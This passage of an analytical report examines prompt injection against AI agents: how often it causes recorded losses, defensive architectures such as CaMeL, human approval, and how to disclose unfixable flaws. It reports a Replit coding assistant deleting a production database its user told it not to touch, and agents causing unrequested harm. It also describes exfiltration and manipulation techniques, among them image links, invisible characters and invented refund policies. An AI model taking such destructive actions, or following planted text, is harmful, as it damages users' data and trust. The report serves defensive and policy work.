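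The attack on LiteLLM did not depend on prompt injection, because it would have worked on a product with no language model in it. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March and spread to several other software projects. Help Net Security also describes the theft through Trivy. It attributes the attack to an autonomous AI bot, while Snyk names a group called TeamPCP, but neither account involves tricking a model.

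The figures in the article don't support its headline either. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents, which means that injection can contribute to many kinds of failure, not that it caused most of the recorded ones. OWASP also counted security advisories for 53 agent projects. The workflow tool n8n had the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. Advisories record flaws, not attacks, and a company that reports its flaws conscientiously will have more advisories.

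Two other cases in the article also had causes other than prompt injection. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database, with no attacker involved, although its user had told it to change nothing. The publisher of postmark-mcp, a tool that connects agents to other software, released fifteen clean versions and then added a line of code that sent users' data out. Tighter permissions might have limited the damage in both cases, but a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not have prevented either.

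### The promptware study

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. The group includes the security expert Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, who has built several such attacks. They divide an attack into seven stages, some of which an attacker can skip. The attacker gets hostile text into the model's context, overcomes the model's refusals, has the model explore what it can reach, makes the instructions persist into later sessions, sends new orders, spreads the attack to other agents or users, and does the damage.

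They applied this scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages each case reached.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

Attacks became more elaborate. Early ones made Bing's chatbot leak data from a single conversation, while some later ones were hidden in an assistant's memory or copied themselves into outgoing emails. By then, agents had gained memory, tools and connections to each other, which gave attackers more to exploit.

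Judging by the works the study cites, however, 35 of the 36 cases were demonstrations or tests by researchers and journalists, including 12 by Johann Rehberger. The trend therefore shows what skilled people can do to newer products, not what criminals are doing. Researchers also have reason to look for longer chains, since another simple data leak would attract less attention in 2026 than it did in 2023.

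In November 2024, a participant in a public contest persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000 after 481 attempts had failed. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial impact of promptware. The hijacking was genuine, but the organisers had invited people to try it, and the money was the prize.

Besides their 36 cases, they cite a theft from aixbt, a cryptocurrency bot, as an example of promptware. One of the two news reports they cite describes the bot as "scammed", but the other attributes the loss of about $100,000 to unauthorised "dashboard access". Someone who controls a bot's dashboard may not need to trick its model, so better access control alone might have prevented the theft.

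### Why recorded losses are small

OWASP found the same mismatch between concern and recorded incidents when it updated its separate list of the ten biggest risks for applications that use language models, published in August 2026. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents.

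OWASP attributes the low count to good defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." That may be partly right, but the count would also be low if the danger were small. To support its explanation, OWASP would need to show that well-defended companies have fewer incidents than poorly defended ones. Few of the companies in NeuralTrust's survey had filters against prompt injection, which makes it doubtful that strong defences are the main reason.

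The incident data can't settle the matter. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and used automated classifiers to sort 6,639 of them. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, and omit attacks for which vendors issued no CVE, such as Comment and Control.

One can reasonably argue that the risk has been overstated. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, so criminals have had years to use it, but the injections that Google found were still mostly experiments and pranks. Criminals also have other ways to profit from AI. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator whose own agents helped break into 27 organisations. An attacker who can do that has less need to hijack anyone else's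 agent. This argument supports a low estimate of current attacks, but it doesn't show that agents are hard to hijack, and criminals could change their methods as agents gain access to more valuable things.

The other explanation is that people fail to notice attacks. A hijacked agent uses its owner's permissions, so an email it sends for an attacker may look routine in the records. Victims usually notice missing money, but they may never learn that someone copied their files. The small number of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that large financial thefts are rare, but much weaker evidence that data thefts are.

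Most of the data also predates the widest use of agents. Khodayari and colleagues used pages from October 2025, Google's comparison ended in February 2026, and Check Point's ended in May. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August. Low losses before these changes are weak evidence of what will happen now that many more people let agents work without approving each step.

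### Data that would separate the explanations

Labs and vendors could run their current detectors over stored records of agents' past work. If attacks have gone unnoticed, the companies would find hijackings that nobody reported. A thorough search that found almost none would make the case for a low risk much stronger. The companies could publish monthly totals for attempts, hijackings and confirmed losses without revealing any customer's data. They would need to use the same detector for every month, so that better detection is not mistaken for a rise in attacks.

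They should also divide these totals by the amount of work the agents did. If agents did ten times as much work and losses also rose tenfold, the risk per task would be unchanged, and the small losses of earlier years would mainly reflect how few people used agents. If losses stayed flat while use rose tenfold, fears of widespread harm would look exaggerated.

Companies can detect some thefts without recognising the injection that caused them. Brodt and colleagues recommend canary tokens, which are decoys such as fake passwords planted among real data. Nobody needs a fake password for ordinary work, so any attempt to use one suggests a theft. If 3,000 companies each planted a decoy where an agent could read it, and none was used in a year, the yearly rate of such thefts would probably be below one in 1,000 companies. However, thieves might ignore a decoy, and other malware could also steal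 it. To account for that malware, companies could plant decoys on similar systems without agents and compare the results.

Regulators could collect better information about the causes of incidents. Help Net Security notes that European rules give financial companies four hours to report a major incident, and that another set requires a warning within 24 hours. Few companies will know by then whether hostile text misled an agent, so regulators should ask for this in a later report, along with any stolen credentials or excessive permissions that helped the attacker.

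These reports would need to distinguish hijacked agents from agents that attackers run themselves. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case of the second kind, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and gained access to personal data. If regulators counted both kinds as "agentic AI breaches", the total could rise quickly even if no case involved prompt injection.

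## How to deploy an agent that can be hijacked

A company that wants to use agents before anyone has a complete fix for prompt injection can try to make hijacking rarer, or it can assume that hijacking will happen and limit the damage. Making hijacking rarer keeps all the agent's abilities but guarantees nothing. Limiting the damage can guarantee that certain things won't happen, but the agent can then no longer do some of the work people want it to do. Most products combine the two approaches.

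An email assistant might be allowed to read a user's whole mailbox, send and delete messages, and answer calendar invitations, all without asking. It would never interrupt the user, but anyone who knows the user's address could send it text. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a hijacker could make such an assistant leak confidential plans, hide an urgent message, or write to a colleague in the user's name and ask them to ignore a security alert. The assistant could also forward password reset emails, which would give the attacker access to the user's other accounts.

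### Making hijacking rarer

A vendor can leave all these powers in place and make the assistant harder to hijack. It can train the model on attacks found by automated red teaming, as OpenAI did with Atlas, screen incoming text with a detector, and release an update when somebody finds a new attack. Users don't have to configure anything, and the assistant can still handle open-ended requests. Fewer attacks succeed, but any that do still give the attacker access to the whole mailbox.

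Standard tests overstate how well detectors work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept rewriting, knowing only which earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a purpose-built detector, stopped every standard attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the size of the increase is more informative than the 28% itself. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple filter between an agent and its tools got a perfect security score on four public tests, and concludes that the tests were too easy.

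Detectors are also less reliable against lies that don't look like instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override*, by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes an agent that settles disputes for an online marketplace. The platform's records authorise a refund of $899.99 for a damaged item, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. An agent that accepts this claim refunds too much while still doing its assigned job. The researchers tested a defence that finds and removes suspicious text. With the defence in place, attacks that demanded the wrong result succeeded 2.4% of the time, while those that misstated the current facts succeeded 12.1% of the time. The email assistant faces the same problem when a supplier's message misstates an agreed price.

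### Cutting off the way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people to remove an agent's access to at least one of three things: private data, untrusted text or a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal the data, so removing one prevents the theft even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

An email assistant needs private data to be useful, and the user can't stop strangers' messages from arriving, so the obvious thing to remove is the assistant's ability to send data out. This second version of the assistant can't send messages, answer invitations, open links or load images from the web. A hijacker can no longer make it forward mail from the bank, but can still make it delete messages, give the user a false summary, or put something misleading in a draft that the user later sends. The assistant can still search, sort,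 summarise and draft, but the user loses automatic replies, bookings with other people and answers that need a live web page.

Willison's rule is sound, but it protects users only if the developer finds every way data can leave the agent, which is hard. Willison has collected many cases in which a vendor missed one. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but the email could include images from outside websites, so opening the email could send data to an attacker. Anthropic let its Claude chatbot visit only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used the exception for links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed that exception.

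OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to ChatGPT. Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me", but he also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect people against someone determined to steal their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that the mode removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful. OpenAI says the mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, and that someone with a personal account can switch it off for a single chat. People may be most tempted to do that when they need the blocked features for something important.

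### Asking a human to approve each message

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea, and Meta intends it to apply until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. The rule requires a human or some other reliable check to supervise any agent that needs all three properties in one session. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any ability to change things, as well as the ability to communicate externally. The assistant that cannot send data out passes Willison's test, but it fails Meta's if it can delete email unsupervised.

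Meta also discusses an email assistant. It could read only messages from trusted senders, but an attacker could take over a trusted sender's account, or a trusted sender could forward a hostile message. It could run in a test environment without real data, which is safe, but then it couldn't handle a real inbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against relying on trusted recipients alone, because the attacker may want the assistant to deceive one of those recipients, such as a coworker.

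Following the rule makes the worst outcomes less likely, but Meta says it doesn't prevent lesser ones, such as false information in an answer. The rule is also a poor fit for some popular uses, such as background work with nobody present to approve the agent's actions. An agent can switch between permitted combinations during a session, for example by researching on the open web and then permanently losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

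In the third version of the email assistant, the user approves every outgoing message. To satisfy Meta's rule, the user would also have to approve deletions and calendar changes. A careful user would stop a bank statement from going to a stranger. But a hijacker could hide stolen data in a legitimate reply using invisible characters, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think even a vigilant user might miss this. The assistant can no longer answer mail while the user sleeps, and checking drafts through a smartwatch or a voice interface would be tiresome.

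Users also get tired. In the study of paid testers that Anthropic published in August, people rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some users turn permission checks off altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. These were programmers approving commands. People may read a message more carefully when it goes out under their own name, but somebody should test this before relying on it.

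Asking users for approval less often might help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may just have more opinions about plans, so this doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully for danger. An email assistant could ask only before writing to someone new or attaching a file. The user would probably pay more attention to each request, but a deceptive note to a regular colleague would go out unchecked.

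Anthropic prefers to have a model do most of the checking, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, beyond Claude Code. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it had found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Even so, the comparison seriously challenges the assumption that human approval is the safe option.

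### Six ways to build a more limited agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at universities and at companies including Google and IBM, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this standard with current models, so they describe six designs for agents that do less.

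| Design | How it works | What a hijacker can still do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results | Requests not on the list, and any task that involves reading |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the wording of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads |
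| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools | Corrupt whatever the reading model writes | Tasks where outside text has to supply new instructions |
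| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the untrusted text | Corrupt the data that the program passes along | Tasks that nobody can program in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Answers that depend on details of the original request |

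Planning first suits the email assistant well. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss before it sees any calendar entries. A hostile invitation could change the email's contents but not its recipient. The stranger's lunch invitation would fail too, because a plan to summarise the inbox includes no bookings. The user loses almost no functionality on requests like these.

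But suppose the user says, "Deal with whatever this email asks for." The assistant can't plan its actions until it has read the email. Ma and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named the action. So planning can't cover the requests that most need protection. A sensible assistant would ask the user to choose an action, which is a bit annoying but much less so than approving every message.

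### What the restrictions cost

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which combines a program written in advance with labels that record where each piece of data came from. Software checks the labels before each action, so the agent can't, for instance, send a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the resulting loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

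*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two weaknesses in CaMeL. Turning on its policy checks halved its usefulness on a standard set of banking tasks, and its labelling can miss secret information. Suppose a program starts with the assumption that a customer is rich and changes that assumption only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the assumption as secret, and an email that depends on it can reveal that the balance is high.

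Their own agent kept its checks on and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts. The team also produced a computer-checked proof that the software tracks labels correctly, though the proof doesn't cover whether a bank has chosen sensible labels and exceptions. Together, these results are probably the best evidence so far that an agent can stay useful under strict limits, but the tests covered only banking.

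*INFUSE* (2026) reported worse results for Progent, a system in which a model writes rules for an agent's tools and software enforces them. Progent made three of the four models measured 64 to 75% less useful, and it didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL reduced usefulness less but didn't clearly stop more attacks either. Yet Progent was the only one of five promising defences that held up when Ma and colleagues rewrote their attacks against GPT-4o-mini. The INFUSE team had adapted both systems to control a command line, and limits on tools probably achieve little when one tool can do almost anything. The team warns against applying its results to every version of CaMeL or Progent.

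Limits on tools also do little against lies about the task. When Zhang and colleagues checked each of the agent's actions against a policy, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% with no defence. The dispute agent is supposed to issue refunds, so a rule that permits refunds also permits excessive ones. Taking the amount from the platform's records would prevent that error, but somebody has to write such a rule for every important decision. For the email assistant, forbidding attachments to strangers is fairly easy, but specifying what counts as an accurate summary is very hard.

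### Advice to wait

Some advisers think companies should not deploy certain agents yet. *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Gartner told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Gartner also worried that agents would book the wrong flights, send company data to outside servers, or complete employees' security training for them. It thought cautious organisations might need to keep the ban longer, since "eliminating all risks is unlikely".

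Waiting makes sense for a company that has little to gain from a browser agent and a lot to lose. The company can easily reverse the decision, and in the meantime it learns from other people's accidents. Enforcing the decision is harder. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the ban futile because employees were already using the tools. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and recommended assessing each service instead. OpenAI has since moved its browser agent into ChatGPT, so a company that blocks a list of browsers may not block the agent.

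AI companies reply that restrictions have drawbacks too. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Auto mode may not have caused all of that difference, since keen users probably adopt such features first, and more changes aren't necessarily better ones. A stronger argument is that people evade restrictions they find unbearable. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who hated approving each action. Nuro thought it too dangerous to let them skip the checks, and one engineer had started building his own automatic checker before Anthropic released one.

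The companies also ask customers to compare agents with realistic alternatives rather than with perfect safety. Anthropic, for example, judged auto mode against an average user clicking through requests. People also accept some risk in other software, such as web browsers, which they keep using even though more security fixes will be needed next month.

The comparison with ordinary software is a fair argument against demanding zero risk, but a weaker one for giving an agent every permission at once. A browser maker can fix a flaw for good, but attackers can reword a blocked prompt, as Bargury pointed out about Microsoft's fix. Companies have long kept software they can't fully trust away from their most valuable data, and they can do the same with agents. A company could reasonably let an agent summarise public web pages today and wait before connecting it to the finance director's mailbox.

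### Who carries the risk

A vendor that relies on making hijacking rarer does most of the security work, and only it can see how its defences perform across all its customers. But when those defences fail, a customer's emails leak, while the vendor may lose some business. The vendor therefore has less reason than its customers to spend money on stopping the last few attacks.

Limiting the agent shifts work to whoever sets it up. A developer can use the six designs above, but Willison points out that such designs don't help people who connect tools from different companies on their own. He tells them that "the LLM vendors are not going to save us". Employers have a similar problem with Lockdown Mode, which doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in workspaces they manage. OpenAI asks administrators to judge whether an outsider could see the effects of each action they allow. A small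 charity, unlike a bank, probably has no staff who can do that.

Human approval makes the user formally responsible. If the assistant hides stolen data in a reply and the user clicks "send", the user is on record as having approved it. Blaming the user would be unfair, because the screen didn't show the hidden data. A ban still leaves the employer with some risk, because employees who ignore it may use personal accounts that the company can't protect or monitor.

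Vendors, employers and users should each be responsible for what they can control. Vendors choose the default settings and can build limits that hold even when the agent is hijacked, so they should be responsible for both. Employers know which data would hurt them most if it were exposed or damaged, so they should decide what the agent can access. Users can reasonably be responsible for a few clear decisions a day, such as whether to send a contract to a new address, but not for spotting an attack among hundreds of routine requests.

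### What a buyer needs to know

To choose between two email assistants, a buyer would need each vendor to publish:

- every way in which data can leave the product, including images, links and calendar invitations, and which of them are on by default
- what the agent can do without approval, and whether an administrator can change this for everyone
- which limits ordinary software enforces and which depend on a model's judgement
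- how often adaptive attacks succeed against the product as customers receive it, with the number of attempts allowed and the version tested
- how much ordinary work the agent completes with each protection on, and how often the protections block something harmless
- how many approval requests a typical user gets in a day, and how many planted dangerous ones users reject
- what records the customer can inspect after a suspected hijacking
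- which losses the vendor will cover and which the contract leaves to the customer.

Vendors already publish some of this. OpenAI lists the features that Lockdown Mode removes and ranks types of app by how easily they could leak data. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how badly people review requests. A buyer can also measure some of it during a trial by giving the assistant a mailbox of invented messages, counting the tasks it completes, and checking what it tries to send. The buyer can't find out alone how often the product has failed for other customers, so that is the first thing to ask the vendor.

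## When to disclose a flaw that cannot be fully fixed

Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. The vendor can often close the route through which a reported prompt injection did harm, but the model remains susceptible to prompt injection, so it is unclear when secrecy should end. Some practitioners want to share successful attacks openly, while others think publishing the text of an attack endangers people. The right choice depends on what the vendor can still fix and what users can do to protect themselves.

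### What secrecy achieves without a complete fix

Coordinated disclosure makes sense under four assumptions:

- The vendor can fix the flaw within a reasonable time.
- Few attackers will discover it before then.
- Users could do little to protect themselves if they knew about it sooner.
- Once the fix is out, publication helps defenders more than attackers.

Suppose a stranger's message can make an email assistant forward private mail. If the vendor stops the assistant from writing to unknown addresses, the fix works however the next attacker words the message, and the usual routine of waiting for a fix before disclosing makes sense. If the vendor only trains the model to ignore this particular message, a reworded one may succeed the next day, and a real fix may never come. Attackers already know that agents fall for hostile text, even if they haven't seen this example. Users who knew about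 the flaw could disconnect the mailbox, so secrecy harms them more than it would if only a patch could protect them. But publication stays risky even after the supposed fix, because attackers can adapt the message. People who agree that nobody can fix prompt injection can therefore still disagree about disclosing a flaw like this one.

An early case shows how private disclosure can fail. The AI security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says there was no quick fix and the flaw still existed months later, when other researchers found it and it went viral on Twitter. The report stayed private for more than four months without leading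 to a fix, and it gave no warning to developers who built on GPT-3 that summer.

### Bargury's case for sharing attacks

Michael Bargury of Zenity argued for openness in April 2025, in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He points out that security teams at rival companies already share malware samples and good practices. Vendors, however, ask researchers to report each successful prompt injection privately, as if it were an ordinary flaw. Bargury objects that blocking one prompt does little for users because another will turn up, "often the same day". Calling the problem fixed can also do harm, since customers may relax while the agent is as easy to hijack as before.

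In his view, a successful injection shows how much power the vendor chose to give the agent. Customers have to live with that choice and can't judge it without seeing what could go wrong. He would therefore treat injections like malware. Researchers who find new viruses publish their hashes as soon as possible rather than reporting each one privately to Microsoft or Apple. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise a file but doesn't let anyone recreate it.

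Bargury still sees a place for private reports, because vendors sometimes take risks without realising it. He wants those reports to be about the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt.

He is right that customers can use this information. If a company learns that its assistant can leak a mailbox, it can restrict the assistant the same day. But the comparison with malware is less helpful in deciding what to publish. Changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, so a list of hashes would stop almost no attacks. Defenders would need a description of the trick or the prompt itself, which is a working attack.

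### The case for withholding the text

In November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox shared Bargury's premise but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Miessler (2025) quotes and answers Cox's argument in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an opponent.) Cox argues that publishing successful prompts makes nobody safer because there is no patch. Even a system hardened against 50,000 prompts would remain open to nearly infinite variations, and an attacker could keep changing a published prompt until it worked. Cox concludes that testers who publish their prompts endanger all their clients.

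Miessler asks whether an injection prompt is more like a zero-day (a flaw that attackers can exploit before a fix exists) or a module for Metasploit (a public tool that packages known attacks). Most security staff would keep a zero-day secret for a while. People once wanted Metasploit's attacks kept secret too, but Miessler thinks sharing such techniques has helped defenders more than attackers. He accepts that defences against injection will never be complete, but says stopping even 50 to 90% of attacks would be worthwhile. He also thinks capable attackers learn little from published prompts, because they can already build programs that generate and combine them.

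This argument is more convincing about skilled attackers than about people who would only copy and paste. It also weakens the case for publishing exact text, because if new prompts are easy to generate, defenders can generate them too. Miessler's evidence on Metasploit and similar tools is thin. He had his own AI system analyse the arguments with at least 64 agents, and he describes the results as mixed but favouring openness. Analysing arguments can't establish whether publication has led to more attacks or better defences.

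Miessler and Cox are closer in practice than their posts suggest. Miessler says the testers he knows publish techniques or categories of attack but keep the prompts that worked against particular clients private. Researchers could do much the same with products. They could publish what data the agent exposed, which permission allowed this, which versions they tested and which setting prevents it, but give the exact text of the attack only to the vendor until it has had time to block it.

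The time a vendor needs depends partly on where the agent runs. Users can't patch a model on the vendor's servers, so early publication could expose them to an attack that only the vendor can stop. But the vendor can update everyone at once, so a delay of a few weeks will often be enough. Users of installed software need more time to update.

The attack on the coding assistant Cline supports arguments both for and against publishing such flaws. Adnan Khan's publication got the company to act after his private reports had failed, but his public test project had already given an attacker a working copy of the attack.

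### Three kinds of flaw

A researcher can avoid much of this dilemma by first identifying what kind of problem they have found. The approach below would suit most cases.

| Flaw | Whom to tell first | When to publish | Best kind of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product bug that an injection can reach | The vendor | After the fix, or after an agreed deadline such as 90 days | CVE and security advisory |
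| A weakness shared by many models | All the affected labs, through a coordinator | After a short, fixed delay | Attack success rate for each model version |
| Behaviour the vendor calls intended | The vendor, to confirm its position | Soon after the vendor declines to change it | Advisory with safer settings, plus a CVE if the default is unsafe |

The ordinary disclosure routine works for a product bug, such as one that lets a coding agent read files outside the isolated area meant to contain it. The vendor can fix that bug without changing the model, as Anthropic did within six days of Microsoft's report in April 2026. Under the CVE Program's rules, flaws that a vendor can fix independently of each other should get separate identifiers. If an email assistant leaks data through both images and calendar invitations, the two leaks could be two CVEs, even though the same hostile message exploits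 both.

Vendors have rarely used this option. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 32 vulnerabilities under the category for prompt injection in late 2026. The true number is probably higher, because whoever assigns a CVE can file it under a different category, such as poor access control.

A weakness shared by many models is much harder to fit into the CVE system. Suppose one style of deceptive email works on agents from five labs. Under the CVE rules, products share an identifier if they share the vulnerable code, and should otherwise get separate ones. The labs trained their models separately, so the same trick might need five CVEs, none of which could list a safe version. Participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk, and a CVE for every successful wording would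 add work without showing customers what to install.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that hostile prompts look like vulnerabilities in a model but don't fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA releases models, so it would benefit from this position, but its approach is practical because an application usually has versions and settings that someone can change.

A published attack success rate would be more useful here. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a report about a machine learning model, unlike one about ordinary software, has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. If a trick worked in 12 of 40 attempts, its true success rate under those conditions could be from 17 to 47%. The researcher should therefore publish the percentage along with the details that Pan wants in bounty reports, such as the number of attempts and the model version. Attackers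 could also use these figures to choose which model to target, which is a reason to give the labs a few weeks' notice.

When a vendor calls the behaviour intended, secrecy has little purpose because no fix is coming. The researcher should still contact the vendor before publishing, since it may have misunderstood the report or may change its mind, as GitHub partly did with Guan's report. After a firm refusal, users need to know how to limit the danger, and the researcher should tell them if that can be done without publishing a working attack.

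The CVE rules support vendors in some of these cases. Under them, a way around a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Anthropic described auto mode to Rehberger as a best-effort classifier, so it could cite this rule for not giving his attack a CVE. The rules also generally exclude risks that an authorised user creates by changing a setting in a well-documented way. But insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities, so a vendor can't dismiss every complaint by calling the behaviour intended.

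Publication also gives the researcher more influence over the CVE decision. If a vendor refuses an identifier for a public flaw and the supervising body overrules it, that body must arrange an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret, the researcher must use the program's dispute process instead.

### Who coordinates reports about AI flaws

The CVE Program has been working on clearer guidance. Its AI working group was formed in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. In October 2025, the group showed the CVE Program's board a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injections, should receive CVEs. The board discussed how to distinguish a vulnerability from a general weakness or an exploit, much the same distinction that Thacker and Miessler argued about. It also supported publishing case studies. Examples of prompt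 injections that didn't qualify for CVEs would probably help researchers more than another definition.

A separate scheme, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, covers AI labs that find flaws in other suppliers' software. It requires the labs to validate their findings and contact the supplier, but adds no duties for flaws in their own agents.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps coordinate disclosure when a flaw affects several vendors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems and lets people report anonymously. Its form also asks whether the person reporting has already published the flaw or soon will, which most other forms don't ask. CERT/CC has begun to handle AI flaws, but few of the AI researchers interviewed for the paper knew about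 it. It could be particularly useful for flaws in products from the many AI vendors that Piao and colleagues found to have no reporting channel.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack could plausibly work on their models too. Someone who finds a widespread weakness may therefore have to fill in many overlapping forms, and a lab they don't contact may never hear about it.

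Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and built a report form with six required fields. It lets a researcher write one report and send it to any number of developers, coordinators and databases. They can also download the report without storing a copy on the server, and send it themselves.

This would remove a lot of tedious work, but sending a working attack to dozens of organisations makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting information about unfixed flaws could attract attackers. They tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. For an injection that no lab can fully fix, the researcher could first send a description and a success rate, and supply the exact text only to labs that ask for it.

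Longpre and colleagues also call legal protection for good-faith researchers essential. This protection, often called a safe harbour, shields people from legal action if they follow reasonable rules while looking for flaws. It matters especially when the vendor declines to fix a flaw. A company's promise not to sue may cover only researchers who follow its disclosure policy. If that policy forbids publication before a fix, a researcher who finds such a flaw would have to choose between permanent silence and legal risk. A better promise would allow publication after a set period, even if the vendor had not fixed the flaw.

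### What EU law has required since September 2026

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but vendors have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026, including those on products already on the market. The EU's reporting platform opened that day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Vendors that break the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

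The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) covers vulnerabilities that malicious attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. A vendor has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It also has to tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If the vendor doesn't do this in time, the authorities may inform users themselves. The vendor need not report a vulnerability that someone found through good-faith research, however, so most of the demonstrations by Rehberger, Guan and Zenity would not trigger the duty. (This exemption is for the vendor and gives the researcher no protection from a lawsuit.)

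Whether the Act covers an agent depends largely on where the software runs. Guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 is not legally binding, but it makes this distinction fairly clear. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers an app that someone downloads to a phone, but not software that users access remotely. It would therefore normally cover Claude Code, which people install, but probably not ChatGPT's agent when someone uses it through an ordinary web browser. The law firm CMS notes that the Act classes standalone browsers as "important products", which face stricter checks, so AI browsers may face those checks too.

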